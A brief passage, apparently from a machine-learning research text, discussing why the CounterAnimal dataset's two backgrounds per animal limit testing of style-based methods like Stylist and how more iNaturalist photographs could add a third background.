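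The test would suit kNN and methods such as GNL, which need only one training style. Stylist needs at least two training styles, and CounterAnimal keeps only two backgrounds for each animal, so there would be no unseen background left for testing. Adding a third would require more photographs from iNaturalist, for example of the same animals on rock.
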